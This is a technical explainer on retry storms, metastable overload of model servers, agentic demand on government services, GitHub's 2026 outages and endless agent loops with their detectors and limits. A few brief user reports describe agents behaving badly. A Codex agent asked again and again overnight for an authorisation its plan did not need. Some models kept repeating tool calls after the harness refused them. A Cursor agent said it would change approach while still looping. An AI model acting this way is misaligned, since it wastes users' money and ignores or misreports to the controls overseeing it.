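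Some of Brooker's readers proposed a breaker that stops retries but always allows first attempts, so users can still reach any records that are available. In Brooker's simulation of 100 clients, this breaker added no load when the failure rate was high. But it tended to open at about half the intended failure rate, because each client estimated that rate from its own small sample of requests. With more and smaller clients, it opened even earlier and blocked retries that could still have helped, whereas the token bucket had allowed too many.

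*RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) addresses the sampling problem by measuring failures for a whole service. It is designed for applications built from many small services that add capacity at different speeds. If a service's rejection rate stays above a threshold for several measurements in a row, RetryGuard turns off retries to it. RetryGuard turns them back on after the rate has stayed below the threshold for long enough.

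A simple model explains why retries are useless in a lasting shortage of capacity. Suppose new calls arrive at a rate of λ, the service can complete μ, and λ is greater than μ. If each call gets up to k attempts, the share of attempts that the service rejects is approximately

(1 − μ/λ)^(1/k).

A service that can handle 1,000 calls a second but receives 1,500 rejects a third of them if clients don't retry. If clients make up to three attempts per call, the load rises to about 3,260 attempts a second, and the service rejects 69% of them. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.69³, or about a third, so the same share of calls fails as without retries. The retries more than double the load but don't increase the number of completed calls, because the service was already at capacity.

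Tavori and colleagues then tested this on AWS. Their application ran on Lambda, which starts more copies of a program almost instantly, and wrote to DynamoDB, a database that takes minutes to add capacity. They raised the load to 150% and compared RetryGuard with three retry policies from AWS's Python library. The default policy uses simple backoff, the standard policy adds jitter, and the adaptive policy uses a token bucket.

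| Policy | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Cost relative to RetryGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.3 times |
| Standard | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.3 times |
| Adaptive | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.7 times |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1 |

About a fifth of requests failed under every policy, as expected from the model, but the bill varied tenfold. Lambda charges for running time, including time spent waiting to retry, so backoff protected the database but increased the customer's bill. Tavori and colleagues add that cloud providers may have little incentive to fix this, since the waste increases their revenue.

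In a second test, on an online bookshop made of four services, RetryGuard turned off retries to the one overloaded service and left them on almost all the time for the other three. The default settings cost more than twice as much as RetryGuard and produced no fewer errors.

These tests cover the minutes when a service is short of capacity, which is when turning off retries is bound to look best. In an earlier run on AWS, Tavori and colleagues disabled all retries, which also removed the delays without changing the error rate. RetryGuard's advantage over a permanent ban comes during healthy periods and at healthy services, and only the bookshop test offers much evidence of it. The method also reacts slowly by design. In the bookshop test, rejections had to exceed 20% for 30 seconds before it acted, and clients can send many retries in that time.

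### Which layer should retry

Each of these limits applies to one client and the service it calls. If several layers each retry, even well-behaved clients multiply the load. In Google's example, one user action leads to 64 attempts. Backoff and jitter spread those attempts out but don't remove them. The usual advice is to retry at only one layer. AWS recommends no retries, or at most one, for services low in the chain, and leaves other retries to services higher up.

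Uber published a different answer in September 2026, using the example of seven services, A to G, in which each calls the next. If D fails and each caller retries once, B receives twice the normal load, C four times and D eight times. A retry budget of 10% at every step reduces the load on D to 1.1³, or 1.33 times normal. If only C, which calls D directly, may retry, the same budget limits the load on D to 1.1 times normal.

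To apply this rule, a service has to know whether the service it called produced an error or passed it on. When B gets an error from C, ordinary status codes don't show whether the failure was in C or in D, which C calls. Uber's solution, called error ownership, uses shared software that handles calls between services to determine which service produced the error. Only that service's direct caller may retry. Uber's engineers considered having each service translate the error codes it receives into advice for its callers, but found this unworkable because Uber has so many services and the connections between them keep changing.

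Uber calculates that little reliability is lost. If D fails 1% of requests, a 10% retry budget at C alone reduces the error rate to 0.01%. This assumes, like Ghadge's example, that a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first. The budget also runs short in a serious fault. If D fails 20% of requests, C can retry only half of the failed requests, and under the same assumption the error rate falls only to 12%.

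AWS and Uber favour opposite ends of the chain. A retry near the fault repeats the least work, since A and B don't have to start again. A retry near the top repeats every step in between, but the top layer has more information about the task, such as whether the user still wants the result or would accept a substitute. Uber's approach depends on all services sharing the same software. A customer's AI agent is outside that system, so it can't tell who owns an error unless the company includes this in its reply.

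### Refusing work early

A service can't rely on every client to follow these rules, so it needs its own defences. One is load shedding, which means refusing some requests early so that the service can answer the rest in time. The short queue in the Amazon simulation worked this way.

A service can also choose which requests to refuse. The USENIX slides suggest that clients label each request with its purpose, how serious a failure would be and whether it is a retry. The server can then drop background jobs before requests from people who are waiting. The slides also advise against dropping requests known to set off retry storms, because refusing one may cause several more.

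Some services give lower-quality answers instead of refusing requests. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes how Google Search, when overloaded, checks a smaller part of its index and turns off optional features. Other services have improved how they choose what to drop. Uber replaced fixed limits on its databases with a system that responds to several signs of overload, and 99th-percentile response time fell by about 70%.

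Load shedding fails when refusing a request takes almost as much work as answering it. Google's *Handling Overload* gives the example of a request that only looks up a value in memory, where most of the work is receiving the message and replying. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 such requests a second, and refusing one takes 90% as much work as answering it. If 1,050 arrive, 5% more than it can handle, the server can answer only 550 because it uses the rest of its capacity to refuse the other 500.

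The remedy is to stop those requests before they leave the client. In adaptive throttling, which the USENIX slides also recommend, a client tracks how often the server rejects its requests and blocks a matching share of new ones itself, so the server uses no resources on them. But this works only for clients that cooperate, so the original difficulty returns.

### Passing on the deadline

A server can also save capacity by dropping requests it can no longer answer in time. Otherwise, each service in a chain may waste work by calling others for a user who has already left.

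Suppose a user will wait three seconds for a page. The first service spends one second on the request and passes it to a second service, where it waits in a queue for two and a half seconds, by which time the user has gone. If the second service applies its own three-second timeout, it will start work anyway and may call a third. The first service can prevent this by passing on the deadline with the request, so that the second can drop the request if the deadline has expired. The deadline also limits retries, since no service should begin another attempt that can't finish in time.

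The method depends on realistic deadlines and on every service passing them on. If a client allows ten minutes, as OpenAI's library does by default, the services behind it will seldom have reason to drop a request. When a deadline does expire, the client can't tell how much of the work was done, as with any other timeout. For example, one service may have filed the inspection report before the next one dropped the request to send a confirmation.

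## Can AI agents cause this kind of collapse?

AI agents can strain a service by raising demand or by repeating failed requests. In a metastable failure, the overload outlasts the event that started it, so strain alone is not enough. To show that agents can cause such a failure, someone has to end the surge in requests and find that the service stays down.

Researchers caused this kind of collapse in late 2026 in model servers, the machines that run the language models behind agents. They found two ways a short surge can cause a lasting collapse, one of which involves no retries. The evidence is weaker for outside services such as the regulator's. Some operators report more demand from AI users, and faulty client software has prolonged outages by retrying, but there is no clear public case of agents' own retries keeping a service down.

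### Retries on an overloaded model server

Zhang and Wang tested a vLLM server under overload. They kept the load at 60% of capacity, raised it to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Each prompt contained about 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and each answer about 400. When a request timed out after two minutes, the client gave up in some runs and retried up to three times in others, waiting at most three seconds before each retry.

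Zhang and Wang also compared runs in which the server cancelled work for clients that had left with runs in which it finished that work. The table gives results for the model they studied most closely and covers calls made in the 12 minutes after the surge. A call counts as answered if the full answer arrived within 14 minutes.

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls answered | Time until service recovered |
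|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 8 to 9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| On | Off | 0% | Did not recover |
| On | On | 13–15% | Did not recover |

Without retries, the server worked through its backlog and recovered, though many early calls never got an answer. With retries, each call produced four attempts, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. When cancellation was off, the server still completed work at 95% to 98% of capacity, but only for clients that had already stopped waiting.

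Two other models gave the same pattern. With both retries and cancellation on, the server answered 28% to 38% of their calls and didn't recover.

### Why cancelling abandoned work did not help

A lasting collapse requires wasted work, so cancelling that work should end it. The order in which the server takes requests from its queue makes this difficult.

With cancellation on, the server drops each request when its client gives up, so the queue never contains a request older than two minutes. But attempts arrive more than twice as fast as the server can answer them, so the queue grows until requests wait for almost the full two minutes. The server takes the oldest request first, which is the one whose client is about to give up.

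Zhang and Wang's traces fit this explanation. When the server did start a retry, there was typically less than half a second left before the client disconnected. Even a lightly loaded server needed about 0.3 seconds to produce the first token of an answer and 4.5 seconds to finish it. The client therefore disconnected, the server stopped work, and the client sent the same call to the back of the queue.

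Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to attempts it later cancelled. The next attempt couldn't reuse this work, apart from a short opening that all the prompts shared. The waste was also hard to see, because vLLM's counter of processed prompt tokens missed a third to a half of them. It counts a prompt only once the first token of the answer appears.

Zhang and Wang limited the server to 100 requests at a time and served the newest first once more than 50 others were waiting. Service recovered, and 93% to 94% of the calls made during the surge got an answer. Service didn't recover when they kept the same limit but served the oldest request first. This supports the view of Farahbakhsh and colleagues that a retry storm depends on the order of work as well as the amount.

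### Refusing retries or attaching them to running work

Zhang and Wang also tested two ways for a proxy in front of the server to stop retries from creating new work: a 10% retry budget and request coalescing. With coalescing, if a client retries a call while the server is still working on an earlier attempt, the proxy attaches the retry to that attempt and sends the client its answer when it is ready.

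The results below are for runs without cancellation. "Later calls" are those that clients made from two minutes after the surge onwards.

| Control | Later calls answered within 2 minutes | Later calls answered within 14 minutes | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 82–85% | 51–54% |
| Request coalescing | 83–90% | 100% | 100% |

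Both controls restored service, but the budget did so by abandoning calls. It refused more than 93% of retries and rescued almost none of the surge calls. Coalescing answered every call, but nearly half of the surge calls took more than two minutes.

Zhang and Wang recommend coalescing where every call matters, because an agent that can't continue without an answer is better off with a late one than with none. A retry budget suits applications where a late answer is worthless. When it was combined with cancellation, 99% of later calls got an answer within two minutes.

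Coalescing can conflict with cancellation. When the server cancelled work as soon as a client disconnected, the retry had no work in progress to join, and service didn't recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, because the client always retried within three.

Coalescing also requires the proxy to recognise a retry. In Zhang and Wang's test, OpenAI's Python library sent a count with each retry but no identifier for the call, so developers have to add one. Even then, the proxy would treat a fresh call from the harness or the model as new work.

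Whether the system collapsed also depended on the size of the surge. After a surge to 1.5 times capacity, the backlog was about 54 seconds of work, well below the two-minute timeout, and all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity, the backlog was about 107 seconds, and one of the three failed to recover. If clients wait ten minutes before timing out, as OpenAI's library does by default, the backlog would have to reach roughly ten minutes before the same failure could happen.

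The test client also kept making new calls at a fixed rate, as many separate agents would, rather than waiting for each answer as a single agent might.

### A collapse that needs no retries

Agents that wait patiently can also bring down a model server. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how servers handle long conversations.

An agent resends its conversation with every model call. Lu and colleagues replayed 216 recorded agent sessions in which the median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and about 98% of prompt tokens had already appeared in the previous call. With prefix caching, servers store the results of processing a conversation and reuse them when the next call starts with the same text, which can reduce the work of reading a prompt by a factor of up to 50. However, the cache has limited space, and a conversation has to stay in it while its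 agent waits for a tool.

They ran the sessions on SGLang, another program for running language models, with two graphics processors. New sessions started at 3.3 a minute. For ten minutes they doubled this rate, then returned it to normal. The surge set off a loop:

1. More sessions than usual were open, and their conversations no longer fitted in the cache. The server discarded those that had gone unused for longest.
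2. When an agent came back from a tool call, the server often had to process its whole conversation again.
3. This extra work slowed every call, so sessions took longer to finish.
4. New sessions kept starting at the normal rate while old ones stayed open. Even more conversations then competed for the cache.

The number of open sessions equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last. The experiment began with 42 open sessions and 3.3 new ones starting each minute, which implies that each lasted about 13 minutes. If slower calls doubled that time, 84 sessions would compete for the same cache.

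After the surge, the share of prompt text that the server found in its cache fell from 95% to 27%. The median wait for the first token of an answer rose from 0.2 to about 60 seconds, and the server had not recovered when the experiment ended more than an hour later. Before the surge, it had used only a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts, so the problem was hard to foresee from the usual measures of load. After a surge of 33% instead of 100%, the server recovered within 20 minutes.

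For sessions that started in the hour after the surge, goodput was 17 sessions an hour, about 88% lower than the 138 in a run without a surge. Goodput counts only completed sessions that took no more than four times as long as on an idle server and produced their output smoothly. The server still completed 80% as many model calls as in the run without a surge, so the drop was mostly due to sessions becoming too slow to count.

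In this loop, a backlog may not drain even when new work arrives more slowly than the server can complete it, because the server's capacity isn't fixed. A larger backlog makes caching less useful, which lowers the capacity. Making agents wait for each answer doesn't prevent the failure, because a waiting agent still has an open session.

### Ending the surge's sessions

To check that the leftover sessions caused the problem, Lu and colleagues ran a second surge of short sessions. A healthy server would have finished each one within five minutes. When the surge ended, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the surge.

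In one run, the researchers terminated those 65 sessions, and service recovered within two minutes. In a matching run, they let the sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. By then the slowdown had spread to the ordinary sessions, and the number of open ordinary sessions kept growing after the last surge session ended. At the end of the run, it was 2.4 times as high as in a run without a surge.

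This is strong evidence of a metastable failure, because the two runs had the same ordinary arrivals and differed only in what happened to the leftover sessions. The later growth shows that the loop doesn't depend on the sessions that started it.

Whether a server recovers also depends on how many new sessions arrive after a surge. Lu and colleagues simulated a larger server at half of its maximum sustainable load and gave it a surge of 300%. The server stayed down when they then reduced new sessions to 20% of the maximum, and recovered only when they reduced them to 10%.

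Surges large enough to matter occur in real traffic. In two traffic records from Alibaba's model service, scaled down to a single deployment, the busiest ten minutes were 16% to 49% above the hourly average. In the simulations, surges of 25% to 50% could cause a collapse when the server was close to its maximum load. A server with more spare capacity collapsed only with a much larger surge.

### Two further sets of experiments

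Two other teams produced the same loop with different equipment. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) describes 12 pairs of tests on vLLM. Both runs in a pair had the same ordinary sessions, and one also had a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst collapsed and stayed down. In two pairs both runs collapsed, and in one neither did.

The two collapses without a burst suggest that ordinary random variation in arrivals can be enough to cause a collapse. Huang and Liu argue that the servers were not simply overloaded, partly because ten earlier runs at a slightly higher load stayed healthy. But those runs are weak evidence because they lasted only 30 minutes, and the two servers collapsed after 25 and 30 minutes. Their results for a larger model are less clear, because it sometimes collapsed without a burst.

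Huang and Liu ran a better control with prefix caching turned off. The server's capacity was much lower without the cache, and they ran it at about 80% of that lower capacity before adding the same number of extra sessions. In every run, the backlog grew, then shrank or returned to its earlier level. The lasting failure therefore depended on the cache and not just on the extra work.

Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, fixed their tests and criteria in advance. They used two server programs, two types of graphics processor and two models, and created a burst by starting 200 extra sessions within a minute. In all 30 runs with a burst, the server found nothing useful in its cache for the rest of the run, about two hours. All 30 matching runs without a burst stayed healthy. In tests of smaller bursts, 40 extra sessions never caused a collapse, 50 caused a collapse in one in three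 runs, and 60 always caused one.

The effect therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory or one program. How often it happens outside the laboratory remains uncertain. Both teams used mostly synthetic conversations on small models, and neither has evidence from a commercial service.

Neither team let clients retry. Zhang and Wang did, but their calls were single prompts rather than long conversations. No experiment has combined the two loops. They would probably reinforce each other, since an agent that timed out and tried again could make the server process a whole conversation twice. But with a ten-minute timeout, a typical wait of one minute wouldn't trigger retries.

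### Slow tools can start the loop

Slow tools, like a burst of new sessions, can trigger a collapse. Valse and Jannesari temporarily made every tool call take 30 seconds longer, without adding any sessions. When the slowdown lasted 15 minutes, one of three servers collapsed. When it lasted 30 minutes, all three did, and they stayed down after the tools returned to normal speed. Sessions that wait longer for tools stay open longer, so more conversations compete for the cache.

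A fault in an outside service could therefore spread to the model server. Suppose the regulator's service slows down on the day reports are due, and thousands of agents wait for it. Their conversations could push one another out of the model server's cache, which would also slow down agents with unrelated work.

Backoff could have the same effect, because an agent that waits 30 seconds before repeating a tool call keeps its session open just as long as one whose tool takes 30 seconds longer. This suggests that backoff can protect the outside service while adding to the pressure on the model server, though nobody has tested this directly. An agent that expects a long wait could avoid adding that pressure by saving its progress and ending the session.

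Restarting a server can also be risky, because the server comes back with an empty cache. When Huang and Liu cleared the caches of five healthy servers and interrupted their running requests, one server collapsed. Operators often restart servers to end an overload, so they may need to let sessions back in gradually afterward.

### Pausing sessions that have already started

Turning away new work, the usual response to an overload, relieves a model server in this state only slowly. The sessions already open still have many calls to make, and each call requires the server to process a full conversation.

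Huang and Liu compared remedies on seven sets of runs in which the server had collapsed. Limiting new sessions ended the collapse in one of the seven. Pausing some existing sessions between calls, so that the remaining conversations fitted in the cache, ended it in all seven within five minutes. Paused sessions resumed as space became available. New sessions still took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 on a server that had never collapsed, because they had to wait for the backlog.

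Valse and Jannesari found much the same. After they refused all new sessions for ten minutes, both servers they tested were still stuck. Refusing new sessions for an hour fixed both, but meant turning away more than 350 sessions each time. Limiting how many sessions could be active, including those already under way, fixed all nine servers without refusing any sessions, and the servers stayed healthy after the researchers removed the limit. Paused sessions waited between six and ten minutes on average.

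An operator can also misjudge how far to cut new sessions. In Valse and Jannesari's main tests, a collapsed server completed sessions faster than it could have with a normal mix of work, because it was mostly handling the early, short parts of conversations. Valse and Jannesari cut new sessions below the collapsed server's completion rate, which should have cleared the backlog, but all three servers were still stuck when the test ended almost two hours later.

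Preventing a collapse seems easier. Huang and Liu's method, which limits the total length of active conversations, prevented a collapse in every run where they used it from the start. Lu and colleagues built BASIN, a controller that orders and limits sessions and lends spare memory to the cache. Under a fivefold surge on real hardware, it achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the goodput of the best existing method.

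All of these remedies require the server to identify which calls belong to the same session. A company that runs both the agents and the model server can set this up. An outside service usually can't pause an agent and can only refuse its requests.

### Rising demand on government services

The cache loop is specific to model servers. For a service like the regulator's, the first question is whether agents are adding to its load at all. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They collected 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions.

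They searched 12 countries with the help of language models and had a person check every case. Out of 2,288 candidate services, fewer than one in 20 met all three of their conditions:

- AI could plausibly make it easier to use the service.
- There was evidence that the number or type of requests had changed.
- Officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Government officials made this link in 58 of the 84 cases. For instance, some German social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.

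Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials and outside sources to have made the same mistake independently. But officials and journalists read the same news and could easily settle on the same wrong explanation, which weakens the argument. The dataset also excluded cases without such an explanation. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The researchers make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused or how common flooding is.

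The study's definition of an agent also includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, and they nearly always submitted it themselves. The study found no clear sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. This could partly be because officials can often recognise AI-generated prose, but an agent that fills in a short form leaves no trace.

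Most of these cases involve higher demand and longer documents rather than retries. Half of the 84 cases involved both more requests and more complex ones, and some submissions to the German courts ran to over 4,000 pages. The closest example to retrying is also in Germany, where people now challenge rejected claims more often because AI makes it easy. A court appeal is a legitimate second attempt, but there is no evidence that these claimants win more often than before.

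The study records yearly totals, so its data can't show whether any of these surges sustained themselves. That would take a record of what happened after demand fell. A backlog could conceivably cause a slow, self-sustaining overload if it led agents to keep asking about their cases and answering them delayed the cases further. For now, Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain as moderate, and the measures that governments have taken appear to work. Japanese officials, for example, used network addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation.

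### GitHub's outages in August 2026

GitHub, which stores and tests code for developers, has linked its growing load to agents more openly than most operators. According to Context Studios' *GitHub Is Breaking Under AI Coding's Weight*, GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its current scale, and it attributed the change to the spread of agents in software development.

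*GitHub Outage* (2026) quotes an August post by GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, reporting that monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Commits are completed work, so these figures measure demand rather than failed attempts. They also combine agents' commits with people's.

In its own account of that month's incidents, GitHub (2026) describes three overloads that developed in different ways. On 26 August, a burst of activity at the daily peak overloaded a database and delayed automated jobs for almost three hours. GitHub said its infrastructure had not kept up with growth and did not blame retries.

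On 6 August, retries made an outage worse. A routine update briefly reduced capacity, and services that were already close to their limits failed. As the services recovered, the programs that run automated jobs received some that were no longer valid. They kept retrying these instead of taking valid ones, which created what GitHub calls a "self-amplifying backlog". The incident lasted almost 11 hours, and engineers had to fix the software before they could clear the queue.

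The outage of 17 August came closest to a metastable failure caused by clients. A new peak in traffic overloaded one data centre, and login checks failed across many services. A bug in client software then greatly increased requests to one of these services. Main Branch, a newsletter for developers, identifies the client as VS Code, a popular code editor, and reports that traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub recovered when engineers relieved the overloaded machines. The service that issues credentials for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, took almost four and a half hours longer.

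Retries therefore prolonged the failure long after engineers had dealt with its original cause. GitHub says only that the retries slowed recovery, so it isn't clear whether the service would eventually have recovered by itself. Agents may have contributed to the peak, but GitHub doesn't report their share of the traffic. The retries came from a programming error in an editor, not from a language model's output.

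GitHub has promised to fix the bug and review the retry limits in its clients.

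## Why do some agents loop without end?

An agent can run for hours even when every service it uses is healthy. If the model keeps producing tool calls instead of a final answer and no limit applies, the run continues until a person stops it or the money runs out.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a chain of steps that leads back to its own start. Every agent has one, and it is a fault only when no effective limit covers it.

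### A loop that only the model can end

One of their examples comes from Bisheng, an open-source project with a separate piece of code for models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Along with each answer, the model returns a finish reason, a label for why it stopped writing. The code then works as follows:

1. It sends the conversation to the model and reads the finish reason.
2. If the model has asked for a web search, the code adds the request and the tool's response to the conversation.
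3. If the finish reason is that the model wants to use a tool, the code goes back to the first step. Otherwise it returns the answer.

The code sets no limit on tool calls, passes or time, so the loop ends only when the model stops calling tools. Each search also lengthens the conversation that the code sends to the model on the next pass.

The code has a command to stop if the model calls any tool other than web search, but that command ends only the inner loop, which goes through the model's list of tool calls. If that call is the only one on the list, the outer loop sends the model the same conversation again.

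### A scan of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for these loops in source code without running the code. They applied it to 6,549 public Python projects that use any of eight agent frameworks. IAL-Scan maps which steps can lead back to earlier ones, picks out cycles that make costly calls or lengthen the history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

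IAL-Scan found 340 possible endless loops. A language model discarded those that looked harmless, which left 74. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that IAL-Scan had failed to recognise.

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
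| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Other | 5 | 4 |

One retry loop in a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can read the answer. Each time the model uses the wrong format, the program discards the error and asks again. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty answer, it adds a line to the history asking for real output and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next request longer.

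The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents loop without end, because a project can contain an unlimited loop for years without getting stuck in it. The scan also leaves out loops that have a limit in the code but make no progress, such as an agent that repeats the same search until it reaches its limit of 50 turns. It covers only Python and the eight frameworks, and the researchers know of seven loops that it missed. In two repeat scans, the language model's filtering varied, and the researchers recovered only 64 and 60 of the 68 cases.

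### How often agents repeat themselves

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured unproductive repetition by counting a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier tool call and got the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped at least once in 29% of its runs on a set of tasks that need many tool calls. The figure rose to 57% when the harness summarised older history to save space. Most of these loops were short, and affected runs averaged 6.5 repeated calls.

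To find out why summaries made loops more common, the researchers deleted the record of the latest tool call from each of 300 histories. The model repeated that call 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was present. Agents therefore often repeat a step because the harness has removed the evidence that they already took it. Missing records don't explain all the repetition, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries the model repeated a call that was still recorded word for word in its history.

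### Three reports from users

*Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range* is a user's report of a loop in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Just after the editor summarised a long conversation, the agent started reading lines 970 to 1029 of one file. It reread them dozens or hundreds of times and used an alarming number of tokens within minutes. Cursor confirmed in its reply that nothing stopped the agent until the user did. The user was running a version of the editor from August 2026.

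A developer reports in *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the model kept repeating tool calls that had already succeeded, in some cases for 37 hours. On one day, 83 requests to the model cost more than £400. The same prompt finished within seconds when the developer ran it again a few minutes later, so a quick test would probably not have revealed the problem.

The third report, *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, concerns OpenAI's coding agent, which a user left running overnight with a goal. From 3 a.m. to 9 a.m., it asked four or five times a minute for an authorisation that the plan didn't call for. These 1,400 to 1,800 messages used up the user's $200 subscription. The agent was also over-persistent, since it kept going after deciding it needed outside help.

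### How the cost grows

A long loop is expensive because the harness resends the history with every model call. Suppose each step adds m tokens. The first call processes m tokens, the second 2m, the third 3m, and so on. Before any caching, n steps process

m + 2m + … + nm = m·n(n + 1)/2 ≈ m·n²/2

input tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 10 steps process 55,000 tokens, 100 steps about 5 million and 1,000 steps about 500 million. Ten times as many steps cost about a hundred times as much.

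In practice the growth slows when the history fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. If the window holds 200,000 tokens, no step can process more than that. Caching also lowers the bill. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, 100 steps cost about as much as 600,000 new tokens instead of 5 million. Some loops don't lengthen the history at all. Hou and colleagues found growing history in only 19 of their 68 cases, and each pass costs the same when a program resends a fixed prompt.

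The effect is visible even in short runs. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on questions that require web searches and other tools. An average run took 9.1 turns and added about 15,000 tokens of model output and tool results, but the model processed 104,400 tokens, seven times as many. The formula gives about 68,000, partly because it leaves out the instructions and the question, which the harness also resends every turn. A few long runs can also raise the average a lot.

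### Limits on turns, time and money

The simplest protection is a turn limit. At four or five messages a minute, a limit of 100 turns would have stopped the Codex agent in 25 minutes or less. But a turn limit can also stop an agent that is making progress on a long task. LangChain tells developers who hit its step limit unexpectedly to check for a cycle. It also says that complex agents can reach the limit naturally, and shows how to raise it to 1,000. By the formula, raising a limit from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the possible cost by up to a hundred.

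A timeout limits how long the agent runs, which is useful when someone is waiting for the result, but it doesn't reliably limit cost. The Cursor agent used a great many tokens in a few minutes, while an agent that waits an hour for the regulator's service may use hardly any.

A spending limit caps the loss directly. It has to be high enough for the hardest task the agent should finish, so an agent stuck on an easy task can waste the whole amount. If the limit applies to the whole account rather than to each task, one stuck task can use up the allowance for all the others. This happened to the Codex user, whose plan capped the bill at $200.

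### Detecting repeated calls

A harness can also detect repetition directly. It computes a hash from each call's tool name and inputs, a short code that is always the same for identical text and almost always different otherwise, and counts how often each hash appears. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the hashes of its last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check because agents kept repeating actions such as trying to read a file that didn't exist, and the existing turn limits took effect too late.

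Some repetition is legitimate. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether the regulator has processed a report makes the same call each time and may get the same answer. In *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, a developer complains that a detector stopped an agent by mistake. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) treats repetition as a sign that an agent may need help, not as proof of failure, because successful runs contain it too. Across the six models Chen and colleagues compared, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, against 33.4% of runs without one.

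A loop detector raises fewer false alarms if it compares results as well as calls. *Tool-loop detection*, from the documentation for the agent program OpenClaw, describes a detector that warns after 10 repeats and blocks the call after 20 if the results are identical too. This detector is off by default because leading models rarely need it, according to OpenClaw. A stricter check, on by default, covers the first few calls after the harness has compressed an overlong history and ends the run after three identical calls with identical results.

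An agent that changes each attempt slightly can escape these detectors. Suppose the regulator's service rejects every upload because it has suspended the company's account. If the agent keeps sending report.pdf, the hash stays the same and the harness soon detects the loop. If it sends report-final.pdf, then report-v2.pdf, then the same file with a new title, every call has a new hash and the repeat count never gets past one. Comparing only the results would help if the error message never changed, but a time or reference number in the message changes that hash too. In *Agent stuck in a continuous loop*, another Cursor user quotes an agent that kept looping over one script while saying it would try a different approach.

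Looser matching catches more but still misses many unnecessary calls. Ye and colleagues used a rule that flags a call if its inputs and result closely resemble those of an earlier one. It flagged 1,307 calls by the original model and a retrained version run at two effort settings, and a language model judge rated almost all of them unnecessary. But the judge also rated 61% of the original model's calls unnecessary, or about 2,500 calls. Even if every flagged call came from the original model, the rule caught only about half of these. Some of the calls it missed were irrelevant searches or needless checks rather than retries.

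A second language model can also judge whether the agent is making progress. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a simple rule first raises an alarm, and the judge then reads a summary of the last 24 actions and the errors they produced. The judge is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. It can catch reworded attempts, but it requires extra model calls and can be wrong.

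### Warnings don't always end the loop

Once a detector finds a loop, the harness can warn the model or stop the run. A warning often gets the agent to change course. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic analysis, a reminder ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached the call limit. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) sent reminders and advice to coding agents that were repeating errors or unproductive patterns. The agents changed course after 62% to 91% of the justified interventions, but they fixed about as many bugs as agents without this help.

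Some models keep repeating a tool call even after it is explicitly refused. In the Gemini thread, a second developer's shopping tool returned an error that repeated calls with the same inputs weren't allowed, but the model kept calling it. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71% of tasks, about the same as without the blocker. A harness that warns about or blocks repeated calls therefore also needs a hard limit.

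### Limits in the wrong place

A limit works only if it covers the whole loop. Hou and colleagues warn about agents that run inside a larger loop, where an evaluator checks each result and sends the agent back if it isn't good enough. If the agent may take 20 turns per attempt and the evaluator never accepts the result, the agent keeps running forever without exceeding its limit. The developer also has to limit the number of attempts, or give all of them one shared budget.

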